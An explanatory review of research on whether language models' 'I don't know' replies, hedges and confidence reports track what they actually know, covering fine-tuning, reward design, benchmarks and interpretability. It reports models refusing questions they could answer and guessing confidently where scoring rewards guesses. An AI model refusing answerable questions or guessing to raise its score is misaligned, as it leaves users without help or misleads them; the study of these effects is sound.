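# Do Language Models' Refusals, Hedges and Self-Reports Track What They Know?

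## How a model could learn to say "I don't know"

Large language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict how a document continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. When asked a factual question, an assistant may simply answer, hedge by giving an answer with words or numbers that express doubt, or decline to answer. Declining because of uncertainty or missing information is called abstention, and it usually takes the form of "I don't know".

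*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), traces refusals to the question (which may be ambiguous, or beyond what anyone could know), to the model's own knowledge, or to human values. Only a refusal for lack of knowledge has to depend on which model is answering. A question that nobody can answer is unanswerable for every model. But whether "I don't know" is the right reply to an ordinary factual question depends on what the particular model can answer, its knowledge state, and further training can change that quickly.

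A behaviour is state-tracking if it changes when the model's knowledge changes. A model could instead learn a fixed rule that links features of the prompt, such as topic or wording, to a behaviour, and that stays the same whatever the model learns or forgets. The two can look identical for a long time. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed findings on whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge. Part of the reason may be that many experiments cannot distinguish state-tracking from a fixed rule.

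### How developers train an assistant

Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to predict better. It gains most of its knowledge of the world at this stage. The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* illustrates what later training adds with the fragment "The president of the United States in 2006 was". A name would complete it, but Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages, replied in full sentences about George W. Bush and his two terms.

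A base model can already produce "I don't know" because people often write it, but the phrase need not reflect ignorance. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) studied a small model trained only on classical Chinese texts, in which officials profess ignorance as a courtesy ("This foolish minister does not know"). The model used phrases of uncertainty more often on familiar topics (8.3%) than on unfamiliar ones (3.5%). Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, did rise on unfamiliar material, but its phrases of uncertainty did not reflect this difference. The paper concludes that language modelling alone does not teach a model to say when it doesn't know something, but one model of 318 million parameters and a few comparable ones are thin evidence for such a general claim.

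Next comes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model continues its next-token training on example questions with good replies, written by people or another model. Researchers also call this behaviour cloning, because the model learns to copy a demonstrator. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a person or an automatic grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

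### What counts as knowing a fact

A model may get a question right by luck or wrong by a slip, so researchers ask it repeatedly. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked a model each question eight times. The question's grade is *c*/(*c* + *i*), where *c* is the number of correct replies and *i* is the number of incorrect ones, and the model passes if the grade exceeds one half.

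They then distinguish storing a fact from knowing it. A model *encodes* a fact if it correctly completes at least one prompt that recreates the fact's original surroundings, such as a Wikipedia passage that breaks off just before the answer. It *knows* the fact only if it correctly answers all four questions that omit this context and vary the phrasing and direction. For example, a model may name the club where Oasis played its first gig, but fail when the question names the club and asks for the band. On 2,150 facts, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98%, but could not recall 25–33% without written-out reasoning. When models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the facts they encoded but did not directly know.

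A model can store an answer and still be unable to produce it. For abstention, the practical measure of what a model knows is therefore how often it answers the question correctly, as asked, over repeated attempts. This accuracy comes in degrees, so *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) keeps it as an average score instead of labeling each answer known or unknown.

### One question, three possible lessons

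For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots in May 2025 for the title of first author Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a plausible title, with dates of 2002, 2005 and 2007. All the titles and dates were wrong; the thesis dates from 2001. Models seldom make this mistake about Einstein, whose thesis many texts mention. Kalai and colleagues also derive a rough lower bound on a base model's errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

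Suppose a developer now adds the dissertation question to a fine-tuning set, with "I don't know" as the reply. Training makes that reply more likely by strengthening whatever internal features help produce it, and several features that could do so are present at once.

Because the question has a recognisable form, the model could learn a fixed rule, such as declining questions about dissertations or about people. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, gives the example of a model that learns never to answer questions about people, and calls this a very weak proxy for abstaining when the answer is unknown.

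A model may also carry a familiarity signal, an internal sign that it has met a name or question before. It could learn to decline when that signal is weak, as it may be for a rare name. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a case study in which the mechanism for recognising a known entity appeared to be separate from the one that retrieves facts about it.

Alternatively, the model could respond to its own failure to recall, declining when no candidate title stands out. An observer can see failed recall in inconsistent answers, but that inconsistency doesn't always lead the model to admit it doesn't know. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates, all of them wrong.

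These three lessons produce the same output on the training example. Adding an example that gives the correct title of Einstein's dissertation eliminates the crudest rule, but it doesn't eliminate familiarity, failed recall, or a subtler rule of answering for household names and declining for the rest. More examples of the same sort help less than one might expect, because people whose names are rare in the training data mostly have rarely mentioned theses too. Unusual cases are more informative, such as a celebrity whose thesis nobody discusses, or an obscure chemist about whom the model has memorised only the thesis title. A network can also learn a mixture of all three lessons.

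Psychologists have faced a similar problem with people's "feeling of knowing", the sense that they would recognise an answer they can't currently recall. *Metamemory ratings predict long-term changes in reactivated episodic memories* describes two leading accounts of how people make this judgement, one based on how familiar the question seems and the other on whatever partial information comes to mind. According to *Metamemory in a Familiar Place*, showing people the cue words beforehand raises their feeling of knowing but generally doesn't improve their later recognition of the answer.

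### Copying someone who knows more, or less

Behaviour cloning adds another difficulty, because the demonstrator's knowledge differs from the model's. In a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued this by treating fine-tuning as learning a function that operates on facts the model already stores. If the model has stored that *Star Wars* is science fiction, a training example with that answer teaches it to report what it has stored. If it has never encountered the film *Solo*, an example that names "Solo" as the Han Solo spin-off teaches it to give a title it doesn't know.

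A contractor who looks up the title of Kalai's thesis and writes it down as the correct answer may be teaching a model that doesn't know the title to guess. If the contractor writes "I don't know" about a thesis that a model has memorised, that model learns to withhold an answer it knows. Goldberg extends the point to models that learn by copying a stronger assistant's output, which may pick up its confident answers without the facts behind them, and its refusals on questions they could have answered.

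Readers of Goldberg's post raised fair objections. One was that fine-tuning that adjusts all the weights may teach the model the new fact as well as the habit of answering. Goldberg allows for memorising, but he worries about what carries over to other questions. Another reader pointed to OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, where the model trained with supervised fine-tuning alone made things up less than the models also trained with reinforcement learning. A third replied that this held only at the largest model size. Goldberg's argument gives a reason to think supervised fine-tuning encourages a model to make things up, but it doesn't establish how strong the effect is.

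The source of the refusal labels affects what a model learns. Labels from a demonstrator reflect what the demonstrator doesn't know, so the model's own recall predicts them poorly wherever the two know different things. Topic, wording and the obscurity of a name may well predict them better. Training a model to imitate these refusals therefore pushes it towards following a fixed rule or judging by familiarity. Developers can reduce the mismatch by measuring the model's accuracy first and basing the labels on the results, though the labels will still correlate with obscure names.

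Schulman proposed using behaviour cloning to teach a model phrases that express uncertainty, and reinforcement learning to teach it when to use them, because the rewards depend on the model's own answers. The result then depends heavily on how answers are scored. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining. They propose stating a confidence target *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, which is nine points at a target of 0.9. An answer with probability *p* of being right then scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) on average, which is positive only when *p* exceeds *t*. However, training on this reward reinforces the use of any feature that predicts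 accuracy, and familiarity predicts it fairly well.

### Measuring the fit between words and knowledge

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses three prompts to measure knowledge, self-reports and abstention separately. To measure knowledge, it asks a question outright. To get a self-report, which is a model's statement about itself, it asks whether the model knows the answer. To measure abstention, it asks the question with "I don't know" as a permitted reply.

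When a model states its degree of confidence, researchers measure calibration and discrimination separately. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. If a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% forecast. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers commonly measure it with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

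A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level. A high AUROC doesn't prove that confidence tracks the model's state either, because a rule that assigns low confidence to obscure topics will score well if those topics are hard.

### Four tests

Interventions can distinguish the hypotheses. The table gives their predictions for a model that has learned to answer "I don't know" to the Kalai question.

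| Intervention | Fixed rule | Familiarity | Failed recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach the model about Kalai, then ask the same question | Still declines | Answers, even if the lessons omitted the title | Answers only if the lessons included the title |
| Reword the question or add other text | Reply changes with the features the rule uses | Reply changes if the text seems more or less familiar | Reply holds as long as recall holds |
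| Ask two models with the same fine-tuning, only one of which knows the title | Same reply from both | Reply depends on how often each has met the name | Reply depends on which can recall the title |
| Alter an internal signal | Neither signal matters | Strengthening familiarity produces an answer, probably wrong | Blocking recall produces a refusal, even for a famous name |

The most direct test is to change what the model knows and keep the question the same. Training text that contains the thesis title also repeats Kalai's name, so the control should be a second copy of the model trained on text about Kalai that doesn't mention the thesis.

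Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned seven models on factual answers and tested, before and after, how well each model judged whether it could answer a question. Accuracy rose in all seven models, but the AUROC of their judgements fell in six. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose from 39% to 51% while AUROC fell from 0.739 to 0.519, close to chance. The judgements did not automatically improve with accuracy, but fine-tuning may have damaged judgements that worked before, so the result does not establish a fixed rule.

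The opposite manipulation keeps the model's knowledge fixed and changes the text around the question. Fu and colleagues tested this with 1,460 trivia questions and a Qwen2.5-7B model that they had trained to judge its own ability to answer. Adding unrelated words before the question lowered the mean judgement from 0.60 to 0.18, while accuracy went from 41% to 42%. Adding sentences that were on topic but wrong raised the mean judgement from 0.60 to 0.77, while accuracy fell from 41% to 40%. There was no untrained model for comparison, so we can't tell whether the training created this sensitivity or failed to remove it.

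Results from the same model show a limit of the failed-recall hypothesis. Among the 1,149 questions it got wrong on all sixteen attempts, its mean judgement was 0.41 when the wrong answers varied widely and 0.81 when nearly all of them agreed. The overall correlation was modest (0.24), and only 31 questions had such near-total agreement. Still, the pattern suggests that a model's judgement can depend on how readily an answer comes, which can make it confidently mistaken when a wrong answer comes readily.

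Comparing how models that know different things respond to the same question requires fine-tuning them on the same data, since otherwise they may simply have learned different rules for refusing. The comparison is informative on questions where the models' accuracy differs, so questions about Einstein, whom every model knows, are little help. An easier check is to test whether refusals can be predicted from the wording of the questions alone. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) studied models that answered questions about a visual scene and had been fine-tuned to abstain when the scene did not support an answer. The models scored well, but their scores barely changed when the researchers randomised or removed the images, and simple text classifiers did equally well from the questions alone. The models had learned how unanswerable questions are phrased. The missing information in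 that study was in the images rather than the models' weights, but a language model that follows a fixed rule could similarly appear to be refusing because it lacks knowledge.

Researchers alter the internal signal by changing a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activations, such as whether the coming answer will be correct. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not whether the model uses it. Steering goes beyond reading the activations by adding a chosen vector to them to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

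Fu and colleagues used a related method, causal tracing, in which they corrupted the subject of a question and then restored the original activations one layer at a time to find where the judgement recovered. In Qwen2.5-7B the recovery peaked at layers 20–21 of 28, whereas earlier work on other models had located factual associations about a third of the way through. A late peak would be consistent with a judgement based on the result of recall, but also with one based on a familiarity signal that formed in earlier layers. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the late signal appeared whether the answer was right or wrong.

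## Training models to answer "I don't know"

Developers can base refusal labels on a model's own knowledge by asking it the training questions, scoring its answers, and making "I don't know" the target answer only for questions it gets wrong. The model may still learn something other than how to recognize what it doesn't know.

### Building refusals from a model's own errors

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) gave the model one attempt at each training question and compared its answer with the reference. Every training example kept the correct answer and added a question about whether the model was sure. The target reply was "I am sure" if the attempt had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. A model that couldn't name a book's author was therefore still trained to write the author's name, and then to say it was unsure. Strictly speaking, this is hedging, although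 later comparisons such as *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) count "unsure" as an abstention.

Zhang and colleagues call the result a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks, but their evidence is mixed. They measured average precision, which is high when a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. On factual questions from domains left out of training, LLaMA-13B scored 77.3 with R-Tuning and 64.1 with ordinary fine-tuning. The smaller LLaMA-7B scored lower with R-Tuning (74.6) than with ordinary fine-tuning (78.1).

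Later projects tested what a model knew by asking it each question several times. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) and *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) both drew ten answers per question from versions of Llama 2, using TriviaQA, a large trivia collection. In the simplest method that Yang and colleagues tried, a model counted as knowing the answer if at least one of the ten was correct. Cheng and colleagues required all ten to be correct. A model that got a question right three times in ten would therefore be trained to answer it under the first scheme and to refuse under the second.

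In Cheng and colleagues' Idk dataset, the target reply to a known question was one of the model's own correct answers, and the target for every other question was a stock reply beginning "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge". On test questions labelled the same way, the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat refused 84% of those it didn't know by this strict standard, but also 43% of those it had previously answered correctly ten times out of ten. Further training on pairs of better and worse replies made the model less cautious. Correct answers rose from 29% to 39% of the test set, and correct refusals fell from 46% to 39%.

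*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* uses its graded scores in knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, a 2026 version of the method. Llama 3.2-3B answers each question five times, each time after a different set of three worked examples, and a second model judges the answers. The fraction correct, *k*, determines the question's weight in training, (5*k* + 1)/6, which ranges from one sixth if the model never answers correctly to 1 if it always does. If *k* is zero, the training target is the correct answer followed by a special token that means "I don't know".

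On a set of general-knowledge questions, the resulting model attached this token to 11% of its correct answers, compared with 50% for a model trained with R-Tuning. The two models had almost the same overall accuracy, about 30%. On new questions, the resulting model used the token steadily less often as the original model's score rose. Putting the token after the answer worked better than putting it before, perhaps because the model can then draw on what it has just written.

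These results could mean that the model's use of the token tracks what it knows, or that it follows a rule about which questions look hard. The paper includes one test that keeps the question the same but changes what the model can answer, by adding a paragraph of relevant information to the prompt. Use of the token shifted sharply, and the share of correct answers that carried it fell from 11% to 3.5%. However, the paper didn't test an irrelevant paragraph for comparison, so the extra text itself may explain part of the shift.

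Yang and colleagues tested whether their models had simply learned a shortcut from TriviaQA by giving them questions on different material. One set had 1,000 questions about scientific papers published in 2023, chosen so that the model could not know the answers. Another had 1,000 questions that it very probably could answer. A version trained to state its confidence as a percentage declined to answer 87% of the first set and 5% of the second. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence against a shortcut, and it does rule out one tied closely to trivia. But questions about new research papers look quite unlike questions about familiar facts, so a model could separate the two sets without trying to recall anything.

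### What unfamiliar examples teach

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, ran the most informative experiments on what this kind of training does. They start from a problem the training process faces. When a model knows a fact, its weights already contain associations that lead from the question to the answer, and fine-tuning can build on them. When it doesn't, those associations are missing. Training can still reduce the average error on such examples by teaching the model one response pattern to use for all of them:

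*P*<sub>unf</sub> = argmin<sub>*P*</sub> Σ *L*(*P*, *s<sub>i</sub>*)

Here the sum runs over the unfamiliar examples, *s<sub>i</sub>* is the target or reward attached to example *i*, and *L* is the training loss. The best pattern, *P*<sub>unf</sub>, is a guess that ignores the particular question. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would make the same guess when later given unfamiliar questions.

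They first tested this on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Two copies of Llama 2 7B were trained in the same way on familiar questions. For unfamiliar questions, the correct options were spread evenly over A, B, C and D in the first copy's training set and split equally between B and C in the second's. On new questions, both copies favoured the right answer when the material was familiar. As it became less familiar, the first copy's predictions moved towards an even spread over the four letters, and the second's moved towards an equal split between B and C.

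The second experiment used TriviaQA and three training sets. One gave the true answer to every question, another replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and the third placed the same number of "I don't know" labels at random. As questions became less familiar, the model trained on true answers made more errors, while the model trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions did so more often. With random labels, how often the model refused did not depend on familiarity.

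The random-label control shows that practice at writing "I don't know" isn't enough, because the labels have to be on questions the model can't answer. A memorised list of refused questions can't explain the result either, since the test questions were new. Such a list is an even worse explanation for the B-and-C experiment, because nothing in the wording of an unfamiliar exam question points to those two letters. The simplest explanation is that the model already has some internal signal of how well it can handle a question, and that fine-tuning attaches a response to it. *KARL* (2026) argues that supervised refusal training relies on memorising refusal patterns. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with Kang's results, although a model could still learn general rules about subjects or wording. Models do worse in some exam subjects than in others, so a rule based on subject could reproduce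 part of the trend.

The experiments don't establish whether the internal sign represents unfamiliarity with the subject or failure to recall the answer. For TriviaQA, Kang and colleagues measured unfamiliarity by sampling twelve answers from the original model and counting the wrong ones. A question about an unknown person and one about an obscure detail of a celebrity's life get the same score if the model always answers both wrong. Telling these apart would require separate tests on known names with missing facts and on rare names with known facts.

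Made-up facts give experimenters more control over what a model knows. *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (2024) describes a method that teaches a model such facts in varying numbers of paraphrases, then trains it to answer "I don't know" to questions about those it has seen too few times or never. Because the model can't have learned these facts in pretraining, its knowledge of them depends on what the experimenter teaches it rather than on how obscure they are in the real world. But fewer paraphrases can also mean fewer encounters with the names involved, so the method as described doesn't separate familiarity from knowledge either.

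### Training on another model's ignorance

Another control is to train a model on refusals based on a different model's errors. Cheng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat, one on labels from its own answers, one on labels from Mistral-7B's and one on labels from Baichuan2-7B's. They tested all three against what Llama itself knew. The rates below are derived from their published results.

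| Source of the labels | Refused, of questions Llama knew | Refused, of questions Llama didn't know | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 itself | 43% | 84% | 7.1 |
| Mistral | 61% | 92% | 7.4 |
| Baichuan 2 | 81% | 97% | 6.7 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that a model needs labels built from its own knowledge. Llama either correctly answered or rightly refused 75% of test questions when trained on its own labels, 69% with labels built from Mistral's knowledge, and 62% with Baichuan's. However, both borrowed sets contained more refusals, and training on more refusals makes a model refuse more often. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of refusing an unknown question with the odds of refusing a known one, partly allows for this, and it hardly changes between the three versions. By that measure, Llama separated known from unknown questions about as well with borrowed labels as with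 its own, even though it refused much more often. Other measures would show some loss with Baichuan's labels.

One explanation is that the two models mostly fail on the same questions, so training Llama on Mistral's labels would have nearly the same effect as training it on its own. A better version of the experiment, which nobody appears to have published, would match the number of refusals and concentrate on questions that only one of the models can answer. After training on Mistral's labels, Llama would be tested on new questions that it can answer and Mistral can't. If Llama answers them, its refusals track its own knowledge despite the borrowed labels. If it refuses, it has learned features of questions that predict Mistral's failures.

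Comparisons of newer methods also need to distinguish refusing more from refusing better. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested three models fine-tuned to abstain, on questions that came with retrieved documents. All three declined more of the questions they should have declined, but also attempted fewer of the answerable ones. Abstain-R1, a 3-billion-parameter model, correctly abstained on 87.7% of the questions it should have declined and attempted 73.1% of the answerable ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its abstention rate while attempting 78.7% of the answerable questions. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) studied fine-tuning on data matched to a model's knowledge. The variant that refused most often on factual questions also refused the most unanswerable ones, as would be expected if it had become more likely to refuse in general.

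### Rewards in place of labels

Reinforcement learning scores the answers a model gives during training, so it doesn't need a fixed list of known and unknown questions. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and subtracted 3 for a wrong one. When they also subtracted 3 for abstaining, guessing was always at least as good as abstaining, and the model guessed more as questions became less familiar. When abstaining scored 0, answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeded 60%, and the model instead abstained more as familiarity fell.

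Many recent methods use a three-way reward of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and a value *r* for abstaining. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being right exceeds (1 + *r*)/2. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the abstention reward gave direct control over the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, base the abstention reward for each question on the model's confidence, which they estimate from its repeated attempts at that question. Their method beat a fixed three-way reward on only 17 of 31 datasets, without losing accuracy.

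*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used an even simpler scheme, the binary retrieval-augmented reward. For each reply, a program retrieves web documents and a second model checks the reply against them. The reward is 0 if anything in the reply contradicts the documents and 1 otherwise, so "I don't know" always receives a 1.

A model could therefore get a perfect score by refusing everything. A penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour discourages this. In the ideal solution to this kind of training problem, the new probability of each reply is proportional to its old probability multiplied by *e*<sup>*r*/*β*</sup>, where *r* is the reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty. When *β* is small, wrong answers almost disappear, while correct answers and abstentions keep their old proportions to each other. If the original model says "I don't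 know" 5% of the time, the trained model would abstain about 6% of the time (0.05/0.85) on a question the original gets right 80% of the time, and about 83% of the time (0.05/0.06) on one it gets right 1% of the time. The trained model therefore abstains more often on questions the original model was less likely to get right. Actual training only approximates this, and on new questions there is no grader, so the model has to rely on whatever internal features predicted the reward during training.

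Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on PopQA, a set of short factual questions about subjects that range from famous to obscure. After training, the model abstained on 55.2% of the questions, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Random abstention would have left that accuracy unchanged. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% of all questions to 26.8%, while correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When told to make its best guess every time, the model scored 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had become more selective while knowing about as much as before. The experiment doesn't show how the model chooses which questions to attempt, and on PopQA it could be relying largely on whether the subject's name is familiar.

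### When the permission disappears

Chen and colleagues' test prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" when uncertain. This matters because models can quickly learn to refuse. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (December 2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues trained models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. In one model, wrong answers on TriviaQA dropped steeply in the first 40 training steps, and accuracy rose substantially only afterwards.

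In a separate experiment, only half the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When Wang and colleagues removed the instruction from every test prompt, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

The model had evidently learned to treat the instruction as a condition for refusing. That part of its behaviour is a fixed rule, because the instruction doesn't indicate whether a question has an answer. The model's internal state may still have played a part when the instruction was present, since a refusal can require both the instruction and a sign that the answer is missing. Wang and colleagues don't say how training scored refusals when the instruction was absent, so training may have discouraged them. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that a developer places before a conversation.

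Allowing models to abstain can also make them abstain too often. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding "Unknown" to the available options leads models to abstain on problems they can solve. An abstention rate measured with one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the rate with another, and a fair comparison has to offer every model the option to abstain in the same way.

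### Reasoning training and abstention

Training a model for one kind of success can weaken the abstention it learned in earlier training. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. An automatic judge, which agreed with human labels 88% of the time, decided whether each reply was an abstention.

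To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained to reason at length with the ordinary chat models they were built from. On average, the reasoning models abstained 24% less on questions they should have declined to answer. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training targets. Letting one of them reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention stayed level or fell. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the size of the effect may be quite different in current systems.

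They also measured abstention in Tülu 3 after each training stage. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training raised it in most categories, though not for questions with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, lowered abstention. That drop would be expected if the training rewarded only correct answers, because such a reward favours guessing.

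AbstentionBench mostly tests whether a model notices that a question can't be answered as asked, rather than whether it knows its own limits. If a problem gives a dog's dose per kilogram but leaves out its weight, no model can work out the amount, and a model could learn to spot such omissions without being able to tell what it knows. The drop in abstention after reasoning training therefore doesn't show that the training damages a model's sense of what it can recall. Models expressed more uncertainty in their written reasoning than in their final replies, and often went on to invent the missing detail and give a definite answer. A system prompt that described when to abstain raised abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models, so at least part of the ability to abstain had survived the training.

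## How models recognise familiar names

In the experiments by Kang and colleagues, fine-tuning seemed to link a response to some internal sign of unfamiliarity that the model already had. Interpretability researchers have since found a good candidate for this sign. It appears at the name in the question, in the model's middle layers, before the model writes any of its answer.

### Sparse autoencoders

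At every layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite the list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *a<sub>j</sub>*(*x*) *d<sub>j</sub>*

Here *x* is the list of activations, *d<sub>j</sub>* is a fixed direction belonging to entry *j*, *a<sub>j</sub>*(*x*) is how active that entry is, and *b* is a constant. Training penalises both inaccurate reconstruction and the number of active entries, so most of the *a<sub>j</sub>* are zero for any one token. Researchers call the entries features (or latents) and label each one by reading the passages that activate it. A label such as "unknown name" is therefore a guess about what the feature does, which researchers can test by steering the model with *d<sub>j</sub>*.

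### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They collected the names of nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs, and had the model complete statements about facts such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest.

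To find features for known entities, they took the share of known entities that activated each feature and subtracted the share of unknown ones. They reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown entities. They ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of entity, so a feature that worked only for basketball players would rank low. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers, around layer 9 in the 2-billion-parameter model. The top "known" feature was active on the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and the top "unknown" feature was active on "Turquoise Submarine" and "Michael Joordan".

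Unknown names also tend to contain improbable sequences of tokens, so the features might only have been detecting surprising text. Ferrando and colleagues checked this on ordinary web pages and found a correlation below 0.07 between a feature's activity and the token's probability in every model they tested. They also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the known feature was active on 6% of the titles and the unknown feature on only 53%, so the features are far from perfect detectors.

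The chat version of Gemma 2 sometimes declines questions about people it doesn't know. Ferrando and colleagues gave it 100 questions about unknown entities and added the unknown feature to its activations, at about twice the size of the activations. Gemma 2 2B then refused almost all the questions, for every type of entity. When they altered the weights so that no part of the model could write in the unknown feature's direction, refusals fell sharply. Adding the known feature reduced refusals only slightly.

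In one example, adding the unknown feature made the model decline to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. In another, the model had declined to say anything about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it made up an answer when the known feature was added.

The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, the unknown feature raised refusals even on questions about known entities, but the known feature didn't reduce them. There is therefore better evidence that the unknown feature can cause refusals than that the known feature can prevent them.

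Ferrando and colleagues also looked at how the features affect recall. Attention heads move information from one token to another, and some carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one such head promotes the names of his teams. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown feature to a famous name made the heads attend to it less, and adding the known feature to an unfamiliar name made them attend to it more. The reduction was weak in Gemma 2 9B, where the top unknown feature reduced attention more than random features did in only one of ten comparisons, though the second-ranked feature did so in nine.

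This makes the steering results harder to interpret. If the unknown feature interferes with recall, a refusal that follows could come from the signal of unfamiliarity or from the failure to retrieve anything. The Wilson Brown example is easier to interpret because the model answered even though it had no stored fact to retrieve. We'd expect this if familiarity controls the decision to answer, but it is one example of an effect that was small on average.

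A different feature, in the older chat model Gemma 2B, seemed to represent something closer to uncertainty about the answer. It was active on phrases such as "remains under investigation", and its activity just before the reply predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. Ferrando and colleagues left refusals out of that analysis, so it doesn't show whether the feature affects the decision to refuse. Experiments that directly steer confidence are more relevant to that question.

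### What chat training reused and what it added

Ferrando and colleagues found these directions with autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2, yet the directions also changed refusals in the chat model. Chat training probably connected refusal to a signal that was already there. Such a signal is useful in pretraining because it helps regulate when the model looks up facts about a name. Reuse of an existing signal would also explain why fine-tuning on a limited set of "I don't know" examples can carry over to new names.

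Chat training did add some things. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once. Each entry in its dictionary has one direction for the base model and another for the chat model. An entry whose base direction has shrunk to zero looks like something chat training introduced.

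Minder and colleagues found that the usual training method wrongly identifies many features as specific to the chat model, because it can erase a weak direction in the base model or hide it among other entries. After changing the method, they still found features specific to the chat model, including features for false information and for personal questions, and several that responded to different triggers for refusal. The familiarity signal in Gemma 2 therefore seems to predate chat training, but some features that lead from a prompt to a refusal may be new.

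### A default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described how these parts fit together in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million features replace part of the original network. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which features strengthened or weakened which others, then tested it by turning features up or down in the original model.

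Claude doesn't recognise the name Michael Batkin. When it was continuing text about him, it wrote that he plays pickleball. But when a user asked in the chat format which sport he plays, it apologised and said it couldn't find a record of him.

The graph for the chat prompt contained a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active on almost any chat prompt fed into this group, which suggests that the group is on by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened it further. The unfamiliar-name features received input from the name's tokens and from a general feature for first names, so they may be on by default for any name. Sport-related features pushed the model towards naming a sport, but they were too weak to outweigh the "can't answer" features.

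When the question was about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activated two other groups of features, which Lindsey and colleagues label "known entity" and "known answer". These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball". In this circuit, recognising the name switches off a refusal that would otherwise occur.

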